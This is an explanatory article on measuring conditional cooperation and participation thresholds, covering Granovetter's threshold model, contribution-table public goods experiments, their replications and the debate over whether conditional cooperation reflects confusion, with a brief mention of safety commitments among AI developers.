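# Measuring conditional cooperation and participation thresholds in experiments and surveys

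## What a participation threshold is and why it is hard to observe

Conditional cooperation is the willingness to bear a cost for a shared goal if enough others do too. Workers may strike only if the strike looks large enough to protect them from dismissal. A government may accept a limit on emissions only if its main trading partners accept one. Researchers in economics, sociology and political science try to measure how many others are enough, using laboratory games, surveys, field experiments and records of who joined what and when. This matters because a common effort can fail even when every member of the group would have joined if the rest had. The same question applies to governments and to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. How many others would have to adopt a safety commitment before a given government or developer did?

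A participation threshold is the smallest number, share or set of other participants at which a given actor will take part. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) gave the concept its standard form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, which places the threshold at the point where an actor's benefits from joining begin to exceed the costs. A rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so a cautious person waits for a bigger crowd than a reckless one. Somebody who will act alone has a threshold of zero. A threshold describes only behaviour, so a person who cares a great deal and has a lot to lose may have the same threshold as one who cares little and risks little. Similarly, a teenager may have a low threshold for joining a car theft that he privately thinks is wrong.

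Behind any threshold stands a response schedule: the full list of what an actor would do at each possible level of others' participation or contribution. Granovetter likened it to an economist's demand schedule, which lists what a consumer would buy at every price, including the many prices that never occur. A yes-or-no threshold is a schedule with a single step in it. Other schedules slope. Suppose eleven people may each pay up to $10 into a common fund, and those among the other ten who pay at all pay the full amount. The eleventh person might follow any of these schedules:

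| Schedule | No others pay | 3 others pay | 6 others pay | All 10 pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of six | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Matching the average | $0 | $3 | $6 | $10 |
| Free riding | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Filling the gap | $10 | $7 | $4 | $0 |

The matcher is a conditional cooperator, someone whose own contribution rises with the contributions of others, but has no single threshold. A researcher would record a threshold of one if any payment counts as joining, and ten if only full payment counts. When people can contribute different amounts, the threshold therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts as joining. A free rider, who contributes nothing regardless of what others contribute, has no threshold.

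### From individual thresholds to a total

Granovetter mainly wanted to know what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another. Write F(x) for the share of the group whose threshold is at most x. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, the participants in the next period are exactly the people whose thresholds lie at or below r(t), so

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

Participation stops changing when F(x) = x, that is, when the share of people willing to take part at level x is x itself.

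The standard illustration is a crowd of 100 people in a square whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 then sees two and joins, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot ends with one rioter because nobody has a threshold of 1. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

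The altered crowd also shows that F(x) = x can hold at more than one point. Exactly one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so participation can rest at one. It can also rest at 100. If any second person had joined by accident, the people with thresholds of 2 would have followed, and then everyone else.

Smoother distributions behave similarly. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around a mean of 25 and varied only the spread. Up to a standard deviation of about 12.2, participation settles at roughly six people or fewer. Just past that value it jumps to nearly 100, because the curve F(x) meets the line F(x) = x three times below the critical spread but only at the high crossing above it. With a standard deviation of 10, the crossings are at about 1 person, between 14 and 15, and at about 100. The middle crossing is a tipping point. If 15 people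 start, participation grows until everyone has joined, but if 14 start, it dwindles if people are free to leave. Granovetter adapted the threshold idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* recounts that Schelling also found that several resting points may exist.

This makes it hard to forecast from measured thresholds. An organiser could learn the exact average threshold from a survey and still not know whether the effort will take off. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. Granovetter calculated that if thresholds in a city run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent and crowds of 100 gather at random, about half of those crowds will produce one rioter or none.

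*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme case of a group in which everybody needs just one other person to go first. The group never starts, even though it is far keener than the crowd in the square. The paper also drops the assumption that people are certain to act once participation reaches their threshold. Instead, the probability of taking part rises along an S-shaped curve and passes one half at the threshold. A little of this randomness made group outcomes more predictable, because someone who joins by chance can keep participation spreading across a gap in thresholds that would otherwise stop it. A gradual threshold like this is probably closer to how people and organisations behave. It also means that one refusal when participation is somewhat above an actor's estimated threshold does not refute the estimate.

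### A high threshold or a low expectation

The rioters in the square can see how many others have joined, but most actors have to decide before they know what others will do, so they rely on what they expect. An actor joins when expected participation reaches their threshold. An observer who sees someone stay out therefore learns only that the participation this person expected was below their threshold.

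Two companies with different thresholds may both decline to sign a pledge. One would sign if two rivals did, but expects only one to. The other would sign if five rivals did, but expects only three to. If both learned that two rivals had signed, the first would sign and the second still would not. Knowing a company's expectation gives an observer only a bound on its threshold. If a company expects three rivals to sign, its threshold is above three if it stays out and three or less if it signs.

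This difficulty arises throughout the study of choice. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (caring only about one's own payoff, or equally about both players' payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer an even split, and two of those four are purely selfish. One selfish type believes that the chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to half. The other believes that it reaches certainty only when the offer is the whole sum. Under either belief, offering half gives the highest expected payoff. An experimenter who took the even split as proof of fairness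 would be wrong about both selfish types.

Manski's remedy is to ask people directly for their expectations as probabilities, which capture differences that an average hides. For example, a company that is sure five rivals will join and a company that thinks zero and ten are equally likely both expect five on average, but they may well act differently.

Expectations can also be wrong across a whole population. Granovetter mentioned villagers who adopt family planning but keep quiet about it, so many people don't know that participation has passed their thresholds. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) bases a theory of revolution on the same mechanism. A person chooses a public side by weighing the rewards of belonging to it, which grow with its expected size, against the discomfort of professing a view they do not hold. The more someone privately dislikes the government, the smaller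 the expected size of the opposition at which they change sides. Until then the person hides the dislike, so outsiders cannot infer thresholds from public behaviour.

Apparently neither outsiders nor insiders can foresee a revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Kuran reports that even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it could succeed. *Now out of Never* extends the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of the regime misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

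A correlation between how much participation people expect and whether they take part is not enough to show conditional cooperation, because belief may follow choice. People who have decided to do something tend to think that others would do it too, a tendency that psychologists call false consensus. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and 48 agreed. Each student then estimated how many others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62.2 per cent on average, and those who had refused estimated 33.0 per cent. The students were not contributing to a common fund, yet their answers showed the same correlation that is supposed to reveal conditional cooperation.

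The effect also appears in much larger samples. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) reused two hypothetical stories from the original research. In one, a supermarket asks a customer for permission to use a filmed remark in a commercial. Among 7,205 respondents, those who would give permission thought that 69 per cent of people would too, while those who would refuse put the figure at 43 per cent. In the other, a driver can pay a speeding fine by post or contest it in court. Among 7,827 respondents, those who would pay thought that 72 per cent of people would too, while those who would contest it put the figure at 49 per cent.

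False consensus alone would therefore produce a correlation between beliefs and contributions in a group whose members ignore one another, as Levati and Zultan pointed out in *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism* (2009). Someone with no better information may sensibly treat their own choice as evidence about people like themselves, but this projection still makes it unsafe to infer conditional cooperation from the correlation.

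A better approach is to fix what others do, or let people see it, so that guesses matter less. The strategy method fixes it by asking a subject to decide in advance how to respond to every possible choice by others, and one of these decisions later takes effect. In Levati and Zultan's experiment, groups of four had three minutes per round to pay money into a common fund, one unit at a time. When players could see each other's payments as they happened, groups paid in an average of 24.9 of their 40 units, compared with 19.8 when players learned of the payments only at the end. Players who could see the payments also let more of the others pay before paying again. Expectations still matter somewhat in this design, since a player may pay early in the hope that others will follow.

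### What a complete threshold has to specify

"We will if others will" is not yet something that anyone could test. Imagine that the owner of a fishing fleet says it about cutting the catch. A researcher would still need to know:

- how many others, whether as a number of fleets, a share of all fleets, or the share of the total catch that they land;
- which others, since one fleet working the same waters may matter more than ten distant ones;
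- doing what: signing a promise, cutting the catch by a tenth, or keeping boats in harbour;
- by when: before the owner acts, at the same moment, or within a year afterwards;
- verified how: by the other owners' word, by port records, or by inspectors on board.

Whether a person joins can depend on who has already joined as well as how many. Granovetter described a person with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have rioted. On the count alone, this person stays out. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have rioted, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he or she in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

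The measured threshold can also depend on whether promises can be verified. A fleet owner who will cut fishing only if five others actually do, and who believes that half of all promises are empty, may wait for ten signatures. For this same owner, a researcher who asked how many others must sign would record a threshold of ten, while one who asked how many must keep their boats in harbour would record five.

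A threshold is also specific to a situation. Granovetter argued that a person's threshold varies from riot to riot because the costs and benefits differ each time and can change midway, for instance when the police arrive in force. A person's threshold for paying $10 in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about their threshold for going on strike.

### Complements and substitutes

In nearly all of these examples, participation by others makes joining more attractive. Economists call actions strategic complements if more participation by others makes an actor more likely to join, and strategic substitutes if it makes the actor less likely to join. Rioting is a complement because each rioter is safer in a larger crowd. Reporting a broken street lamp is a substitute because one call to the council is enough. The person in the table who fills the gap also treats contributions as substitutes.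 In at least one field experiment, protest proved to be a substitute, although it looks like a textbook complement.

The usual kind of threshold presupposes complements. In Granovetter's model, the net benefit of joining can rise and fall as participation grows, but it can change sign only once, from negative to positive. Some ordinary behaviour violates this condition. A visitor to an unfamiliar town avoids an empty restaurant, enters a busier one, and walks away from one with an unbearable queue. A cautious rioter joins when half the crowd has joined but leaves when the total passes 90 per cent, for fear that so large a riot will bring reprisals. Such people take part only between a lower and an upper threshold. With pure substitutes there is only an upper threshold, and the total may never settle. For example, if every member of a group takes part whenever fewer than half did so last time,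 attendance can alternate for ever between nobody and everybody.

People also sometimes act together without responding to one another. When people on a street open their umbrellas at the same time, they are mostly responding to the rain, an example Granovetter took from the sociologist Max Weber. If nearly all thresholds are at 0 or 100 per cent, there is no influence between people for the model to explain, even if the result looks like a wave of imitation.

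A researcher who asks "How many others would have to join before you did?" assumes that people become more willing to join as more others do. Someone who joins only when too few others have cannot truthfully answer with a number, but may well give one anyway. Asking what people would do if none, a few, most or all of the others joined takes longer, but it can also identify people whose willingness to join falls as participation grows, or rises and then falls.

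## The contribution-table experiment and its replications

Economists measure a person's whole response schedule with a contribution table, a form of the strategy method. Each person writes down how much they would pay into a common fund for each average amount the other members might pay. Most versions copy an experiment with 44 students in Zurich that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr described in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001).

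The students played a public goods game, an experiment in which each player gains by keeping money but the group gains most if everyone contributes. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, including those who had put in nothing. A member who contributed g tokens therefore earned

payoff = 20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributed by all four).

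A contributed token is worth 0.4 tokens to the person who gives it and 1.6 to the group. Each of the four players earns 20 tokens if they all keep everything and 32 if they all contribute everything. If one gives all 20 and the others nothing, the giver ends up with 8 and each of the others with 28. Someone who cares only about their own money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

Giving a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens, however much the others give. In monetary terms, then, contributions are neither complements nor substitutes, unlike acts of rioting. Students who understand the game and still give more when others give more must have some other motive, such as fairness or a dislike of being the only one who pays. The experiment isolates such motives and leaves out the material reasons that strikers or governments may have for waiting until others join, so a threshold measured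 in the laboratory reflects only some of their reasons for joining.

### Two decisions and a four-sided die

Each student made two decisions without knowing what anybody else had chosen. The first was the unconditional contribution, a single number. The second was the table, which had 21 rows, one for each average contribution of the other three members from 0 to 20, rounded to whole tokens. In each row, the students entered what they would give. All of them had first answered ten control questions about the payoffs correctly, and they had as much time as they wanted.

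Every student had a number from 1 to 4 within the group, and one participant then threw a four-sided die. In each group, the three students whose numbers did not come up made their unconditional contributions. The student whose number came up contributed the amount listed in their table for the average of those three contributions.

Fischbacher and colleagues illustrated the procedure with unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens. Suppose the die selects the student who chose 10. An entry from that student's contribution table then replaces the 10. The other three gave 6 on average, and the selected student had entered 5 in the row for 6, so the group's total is 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens. Each member receives 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 tokens from the project.

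| Player | Contributed | Kept | From the project | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 16 | 9.2 | 25.2 |
| Second | 6 | 14 | 9.2 | 23.2 |
| Third | 8 | 12 | 9.2 | 21.2 |
| Fourth | 5 | 15 | 9.2 | 24.2 |

The fourth player would have earned 27.2 tokens by entering a zero in that row. Giving 5 instead cost this player 3 tokens and earned each of the others 2.

The procedure gives people a reason to answer truthfully. By the time a table counts, the other three contributions are fixed, so no entry can influence them. Each token entered in the row that counts reduces a person's earnings by 0.6 tokens, so people who care only about money do best by entering 21 zeros. People who want to match the others do best by entering the matching number in every row, because any row might be the one that counts.

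The unconditional contribution is harder to interpret, because a selfish player might give something in the hope of raising the contribution set by the fourth player's table. The selfish player profits only if each extra token draws more than 1.5 further tokens from the fourth player, since every token in the project returns only 0.4 to each player. Someone who expects the fourth player to have a sharp threshold might take that risk.

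The incentive is also weaker in the rows for high contributions. Unconditional contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, so a row near 20 was unlikely to affect payment. Students who guessed this had little money at stake in the top rows, where a high threshold would show up.

Even so, the table separates free riders, who enter zero at every level of others' contributions, from pessimistic conditional cooperators, whose entries rise with those levels. An ordinary game cannot distinguish the two, as Gächter (2006) pointed out in *Conditional cooperation*. False consensus cannot produce the rise, because the experimenter supplies the levels of others' contributions. Nor could the students use a rising table to build a reputation, because they knew they would play only once.

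### What the students entered

The average entry rose with the average contribution of the others, but individual tables varied widely. Half the students, 22 of the 44, were conditional cooperators. Four of them matched the others exactly in every row. Sixteen, including those four, never lowered their contribution as the others' average rose, and most of the rest had tables with a clear upward trend and a few small dips.

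Thirteen students were free riders who entered zero in all 21 rows. Six had hump-shaped tables. On average, they nearly matched the others' contributions up to about 10 tokens, then gave steadily less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three, one offered a single token in every row and two followed no recognisable pattern.

The conditional cooperators mostly gave less than the others did, which Fischbacher and colleagues called a self-serving bias. Only 11.9 per cent of their entries exceeded the others' average. Someone with such a table will join a common effort but always do slightly less than their share, which matters when people play repeatedly.

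The single unconditional choices broadly agreed with the tables. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, students with hump-shaped tables 9.0, and free riders 2.0. The free riders gave more than they entered in their tables, and the strategic gamble described above may explain some of the difference. After the experiment the students filled in another table with no money at stake, and the results were almost identical.

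A sample of 44 people is too small to estimate the share of each type precisely. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way for the 50 per cent share of conditional cooperators.

### Reading a threshold off a table

A person's threshold in a contribution table is the lowest average contribution by the others at which the person gives enough to count as taking part. It therefore depends on how much the researcher decides a person must give to count.

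*Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, a study of twins, lists the average entry in each of the 21 rows for 282 people. They gave 1.00 on average when the others gave nothing, 5.06 when the others gave 8, and 9.98 when the others gave 20. The following table shows the thresholds for these averages and for three invented people: an exact matcher, someone who gives half of what the others give (rounded down), and someone with a hump-shaped table who matches the others up to 10 tokens and then gives one token less for each further token they give.

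| Respondent | Gives at least 1 | Gives at least 5 | Gives at least 10 | Gives all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matcher | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Half-matcher | 2 | 10 | 20 | never |
| Hump-shaped | from 1 to 19 | from 5 to 15 | only at 10 | never |
| Average of the twin study | 0 | 8 | never | never |

The half-matcher has a threshold of 2 if any contribution counts and no threshold if only a full contribution counts. The person with the hump-shaped table has a lower and an upper threshold, which move closer together as the cut-off rises. To draw Granovetter's curve F(x) from such tables, a researcher has to pick a cut-off, and each cut-off gives a different curve.

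The last row also shows that a group average can hide a threshold. The average contribution in the twin study never reaches 10 tokens, because 24.8 per cent of the participants were free riders, who pull the average down in every row. Without them, the average reaches 10 tokens when the others give 13, so the typical contributor has a threshold for giving half of the endowment.

Summarizing a person's answers as a single slope loses even more information. *The determinants of trust*, a study with large representative samples from six OECD countries, used a shorter table in which people had 10 units to contribute and answered for 11 possible averages. It measured conditional cooperation as the slope of the straight line that best fits a person's answers. This works well for ranking people by how strongly they respond to others, but it cannot recover a threshold. For example, one person might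 give nothing until the others average 1 and all 10 units from then on, while another might give nothing until the others average 10 and then give all 10. The best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.45 for both, although the first person has the lowest possible positive threshold and the second has the highest.

No cut-off is needed to classify people's types when they have only two choices. *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* (2023) compares people's types from contribution tables with their types in a two-player game in which each player either sends money or keeps it. Each player earns 20 if both send and 10 if both keep. If only one sends, the sender earns nothing and the keeper earns 30. The second player decides in advance how to respond to each choice by the first. A conditional cooperator sends only if the first player sends, and a "mismatcher" does the opposite,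 treating the two contributions as substitutes. However, with only one other player, a threshold can only be zero, one or nonexistent.

Contribution tables also don't show how many other people contribute. A rounded average of 7 tokens could mean that all three others gave 7, or that one gave 20 and two gave nothing. Someone might contribute in the first case but not in the second, yet both fall in the same row. The table therefore gives a threshold in tokens per person, and converting it to a number of participants requires an assumption about how contributions are distributed.

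### Replications and the shares of each type

The Zurich result has broadly held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled data from 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Researchers had not always used the same criteria to sort people into types, so Thöni and Volk refined the definitions to settle ambiguous cases and applied them to everyone. Conditional cooperation remained the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. Hardly anyone gave a substantial amount regardless of what the others did. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the shares from this analysis as 61.3 per cent conditional cooperators, 19.2 per cent free riders and 10.4 per cent with hump-shaped tables.

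The original experiment thus seems to have found somewhat too few conditional cooperators and too many free riders, but the differences are small enough to be chance in a sample of 44. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, gave the same table to 140 students in Zurich and found shares in between. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found a proportion of conditional cooperators similar to that in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types. FORRT's entry on *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, part of an online atlas of replications, records that outcome as mixed.

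A Hungarian replication, *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), collected contribution tables online from 265 people, mostly university students. Participants imagined having 10,000 forints (about 25 euros) each and were not paid. Under the 2001 classification rules, 80.4 per cent were conditional cooperators and 6.8 per cent were free riders.

| Source | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped |
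|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% |
| Thöni and Volk | over 7,000 | 61.3% | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, by the 2001 rules | 265 | 80.4% | 6.8% | 0.7% |

These results do not necessarily show that Hungarians are unusually cooperative. The respondents had no money at stake, so generosity cost them nothing, and exact matching is an easy rule to apply to a list of numbers. Only 54 per cent of them correctly answered the harder of two questions about the payoffs. However, *New Categories* cites other research in which payment made no difference to contributions. The respondents who answered both questions correctly contributed about as much as the rest, and were more likely to match exactly (55.1 per cent, against 42.6 per cent of the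 whole sample). So misunderstanding of the payoffs probably does not explain the high share of matchers, although the lack of payment might.

The paper's main argument is about the original definitions, which count as a conditional cooperator anyone whose contributions show a significant positive correlation with those of the others. Someone who always gives a tenth of what the others give meets this test. *New Categories* reserves the word "cooperator" for people who at least match the others, and counts as free riders both those who stay below 25 per cent of their endowment in every row and those who never exceed the others' average. Under these rules, the share of free riders in the same 265 tables rises from 6.8 to 24.2 per cent, and 60.7 per cent are cooperators of some kind.

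Other researchers define free riders differently. *No association between genetic variants in MAOA, OXTR, and AVPR1a and cooperative strategies* counts anyone who never gives more than 4 of 20 tokens as a free rider. Some studies allow one token, while others set a limit on a person's average contribution. Each definition sets a different cut-off for taking part. A reader who wants to know what share of people would join "if enough others did" should therefore look at the full tables before the percentages, because the choice of cut-off alone can change the percentages by a factor of three.

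One way around this is to let an algorithm group similar tables. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report that an earlier analysis of this kind classed 38.8 per cent of people as strong conditional cooperators, who match the others' contributions exactly or nearly so. Hausladen and colleagues report that the same analysis classed 18.9 per cent as weak conditional cooperators and 25.8 per cent as mainly maximising their own earnings. Weak conditional cooperators contribute at most half as much as the others. If joining means contributing more than half the endowment, they will never join, even though their contributions rise with those of others.

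Results from villages are messier than results from universities. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) sorted players in 134 Honduran villages by how their contributions responded to those of their groups in repeated play. It found 48.4 per cent conditional cooperators, 8.5 per cent free riders and 3.1 per cent with a hump-shaped response, while 40.0 per cent fitted none of these types. Contributions in repeated play depend on expectations and past experience, so these shares are not directly comparable with those from contribution tables. Still, they give reason to doubt that four categories cover everyone outside the laboratory.

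### The people who give less when others give a lot

Only about 10 per cent of participants fill in hump-shaped tables, typically raising their contributions until the others give about half of what they could, and then cutting back. The pattern has appeared in laboratories in several countries and among users of a common forest in rural Ethiopia. Researchers have often treated it as noise, but Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, argue that it is too regular for that.

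Such behaviour makes sense if a project needs only a certain amount of effort. Once enough hunters have joined a hunt to bring down the animal, another one adds little. Otsubo and colleagues simulated populations in which four strategies competed over 50,000 generations: always contributing, never contributing, conditional cooperation and the hump-shaped strategy. When groups had 12 members and the project's success depended heavily on contributions passing the halfway mark, about 56 per cent of the population ended up with the hump-shaped strategy and about 23 per cent always contributed. Contributions also stayed much higher than in simulations without the hump-shaped strategy.

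This happens because a group made up entirely of hump-shaped players stops just short of the halfway mark, so one unconditional contributor is enough to push it over. In the Zurich game, every token adds the same amount to the project, so giving less above the halfway mark serves no such purpose. The simulation therefore offers a reason why people might bring the habit into the laboratory, but no direct evidence that they do. Hump-shaped players matter for measuring thresholds because about one person in ten has an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

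### Predicting how contributions fall

When people play a public goods game several times, their contributions usually start well above zero and then decline. They might be growing more pessimistic about one another, or they might prefer to give a little less than they expect the others to give. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need both a response schedule and a measure of expectations, and Fischbacher and Gächter collected both from 140 students.

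Each student filled in a contribution table and played ten rounds of the ordinary game, in groups that the experimenters reshuffled after every round. In each round, students estimated the average contribution of the other three members and earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. Half the sessions began with the table and half ended with it. The order had no detectable effect on the table entries, so watching contributions fall over ten rounds did not noticeably change how much students said they would contribute at each level of contribution by the others.

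The prediction for each round is easy to make. If a student expects the others to give 7 tokens and has entered 4 in the row for 7, the predicted contribution is 4. The next step is to work out where the expectation comes from. Fischbacher and Gächter found that students adjusted their beliefs part of the way towards what they had just seen:

new belief = 0.118 + 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × previous belief.

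Suppose the student expected 8 tokens last time and the others gave only 6. The formula puts the new belief at about 7.2. Rounding this to 7 and looking up the table gives the prediction of 4. Actual contributions, however, tended to be higher than the tables implied. The best-fitting equation was

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × prediction from the table + 0.666 × belief.

For this student it gives about 5.2 tokens, between the 4 in the table and the 7 that would match the others. People were more willing to go along with others in the repeated game than they had indicated in their tables. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been investing in cooperation to keep other people's expectations and contributions up. Consistent with this, among students whom the experimenters could classify, the weight on the table rose from 0.385 in the first five rounds to 0.614 in the last five,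 when fewer rounds remained in which to benefit from such an investment. A threshold from a one-off table may therefore be too high when the same people will keep meeting, because it leaves out any benefit from encouraging others.

To find out what drives the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game with players who began with the students' first-round contributions and beliefs. When all the simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, even though beliefs changed according to the formula above. When the players instead followed the students' real tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. The decline therefore began with people giving less than they expected others to give, and their expectations then fell as contributions did.

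The simulated averages matched the actual ones very closely. A regression of actual on simulated contributions had a slope of 1.002 and an intercept of −0.036, where a perfect fit would have 1 and 0. This is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it appears, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the weights in both equations from the same ten rounds they simulated. A version in which players expected others to repeat their last contributions predicted a much faster decline than the real one. The tables correctly indicated that cooperation would fall, but predicting the speed required knowing how people update their expectations.

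A short calculation shows why contributions fall so far. The average schedule in the tables was close to a straight line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

If everyone followed this line and expected the others to repeat their last contributions, a start of 8 tokens would lead to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8 and 2.1, and finally settle at about 1.7, where people give as much as they expect others to give. This is the same condition as F(x) = x in Granovetter's model, but this line has only one resting point and no tipping point. Even if everyone began by giving all 20 tokens, contributions would fall to 9.5 in the next round and 5.0 in the one after, so greater initial optimism would raise contributions for only a few rounds.

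Differences between people mattered surprisingly little for the decline. When Fischbacher and Gächter gave every simulated player the same average schedule, contributions fell in nearly the same way until the last few rounds, when they levelled off too early. Free riders speed up the decline, but it would happen without them. Replacing a single person mattered so much in Granovetter's crowd because people there switched sharply from staying out to joining. When people raise their contributions gradually, forecasters can predict the total largely from the average schedule. An average is therefore more likely to be good enough for forecasting when the real decision resembles choosing an amount than when it resembles signing or refusing to sign.

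The predictions were much less accurate for individuals than for the group. The equation that used tables and beliefs explained about a third of the variation in contributions, and the correlation between actual contributions and those in the best simulation was only 0.46. Although 23 per cent of the students had entered zeros throughout their tables, only 14 per cent gave nothing in any of the ten rounds, so at least some of the declared free riders contributed in one or more rounds.

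Hausladen and colleagues found similar instability in a much larger collection of repeated games, with 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They grouped players by how their contributions changed over time, then estimated when each group was in a cooperative or an uncooperative frame of mind. About 21.4 per cent were "Switchers", who often went back and forth between the two. A Switcher may stop contributing only briefly, so a researcher would need to see several decisions before concluding that participation by others had fallen below that person's threshold.

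## Whether contribution tables measure a preference or confusion

Economists usually take a rising contribution table as a sign of fairness, but it could also reflect confusion. Someone who does not realize that every token they contribute loses them money may think that contributing is profitable as long as others contribute too. They could then fill in the table as a conditional cooperator would, even if they cared only about money.

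*Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes a focus group in which many participants mistook a standard public goods game for an assurance game, where everyone does best if all contribute but a lone contributor loses out. They called contributing risky and saw keeping the money as a safe second best. In a real assurance game, contributions are strategic complements, so it makes sense to contribute only if enough others do. The contribution tables of people who make this mistake therefore record thresholds for an assurance game rather than for the public goods game they are playing.

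### Filling in the table with computers as partners

To test for confusion, researchers can replace the other players with computer programs that receive no money. Nobody then gains from a contribution, so both selfish and fair-minded people should enter zero in all 21 rows of the contribution table. Anything they give must come from something other than concern for their partners.

Cotten and colleagues recount how Ferraro and Vossler did this in a repeated game. Eighty students played with one another, and another 80 played with virtual players that copied the first group's choices, so each student in the second group saw the same contributions as a "twin" in the first. Afterwards, students could open a sealed envelope listing the virtual players' choices to check that nobody had deceived them. Students contributed 32.5 per cent of their money when playing with people and 16.8 per cent,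 about half as much, when playing with virtual players, where giving could benefit nobody else.

Two research teams applied the same idea to the contribution table: Ferraro and Vossler (2010), in *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, with 40 people, and Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, with 72. About half the participants in both experiments were conditional cooperators, and the overall mix of types closely resembled the mix in experiments with human partners, as Katuščák and Miklánek (2022) note in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*

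Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also found that people who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more. Conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game, even though everyone had answered the usual control questions. On this view, free riders are mainly people who understand the payoffs.

Both samples were small, and neither team had the same people fill in a table for each kind of partner. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people in Lausanne fill in both tables, with real money at stake in each. Before starting the computer version, each person had to click a button to confirm they were in a group with only the computer.

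| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Exact matchers (included in the row above) | 10% | 8% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average entry, out of 20 tokens | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Of the 638 people who cooperated conditionally with humans, 550 did the same with computers and 61 switched to free riding. Only those 61, or 7 per cent of the whole sample, filled in both tables exactly as someone concerned with fairness would.

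The starting entries in the table also mattered. When the experimenters had filled every row with zero, 19 of 64 people were free riders towards the computers, compared with 1 of 64 when they had filled every row with 20. Changing an entry took little effort, so people who knew what they wanted should have ended up with similar tables either way.

### Whether people took the computers seriously

One reply is that participants did not take in that they were playing with computers. *Conditional cooperation: Kindness or confusion* (2016), a blog post by an economist who had run experiments with the contribution table, points out that people contribute to common funds all the time but almost never cooperate with a computer. Participants were therefore more likely to misunderstand the game with computers than the game with people. Conditional cooperation also normally changes when the incentives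 change, so the blogger takes the nearly identical results with computers as a sign that participants had missed the difference.

This reply is weaker against the Lausanne experiment, where people filled in both tables, confirmed that they understood, and free rode more often with computers. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin add that a suspicious participant might equally believe that the supposed humans are computers. They also consider whether cooperation is such a strong habit that it carries over to machines. The table would then measure something real, but people would be following the habit regardless of whether anyone benefits.

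The researchers also disagree about how to tell who is confused. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West asked players whether the contribution that earns them the most depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no. The blogger thinks this question tests knowledge of game theory, and that many players who answer yes understand the situation perfectly well.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave people more training, including ten control questions that they had to answer correctly before continuing. Participants were then asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others gave 30 tokens in total. By this measure, only 2.5 per cent of people in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second misunderstood the game. The mix of types now differed significantly between human and computer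 partners, and people contributed more when playing with humans.

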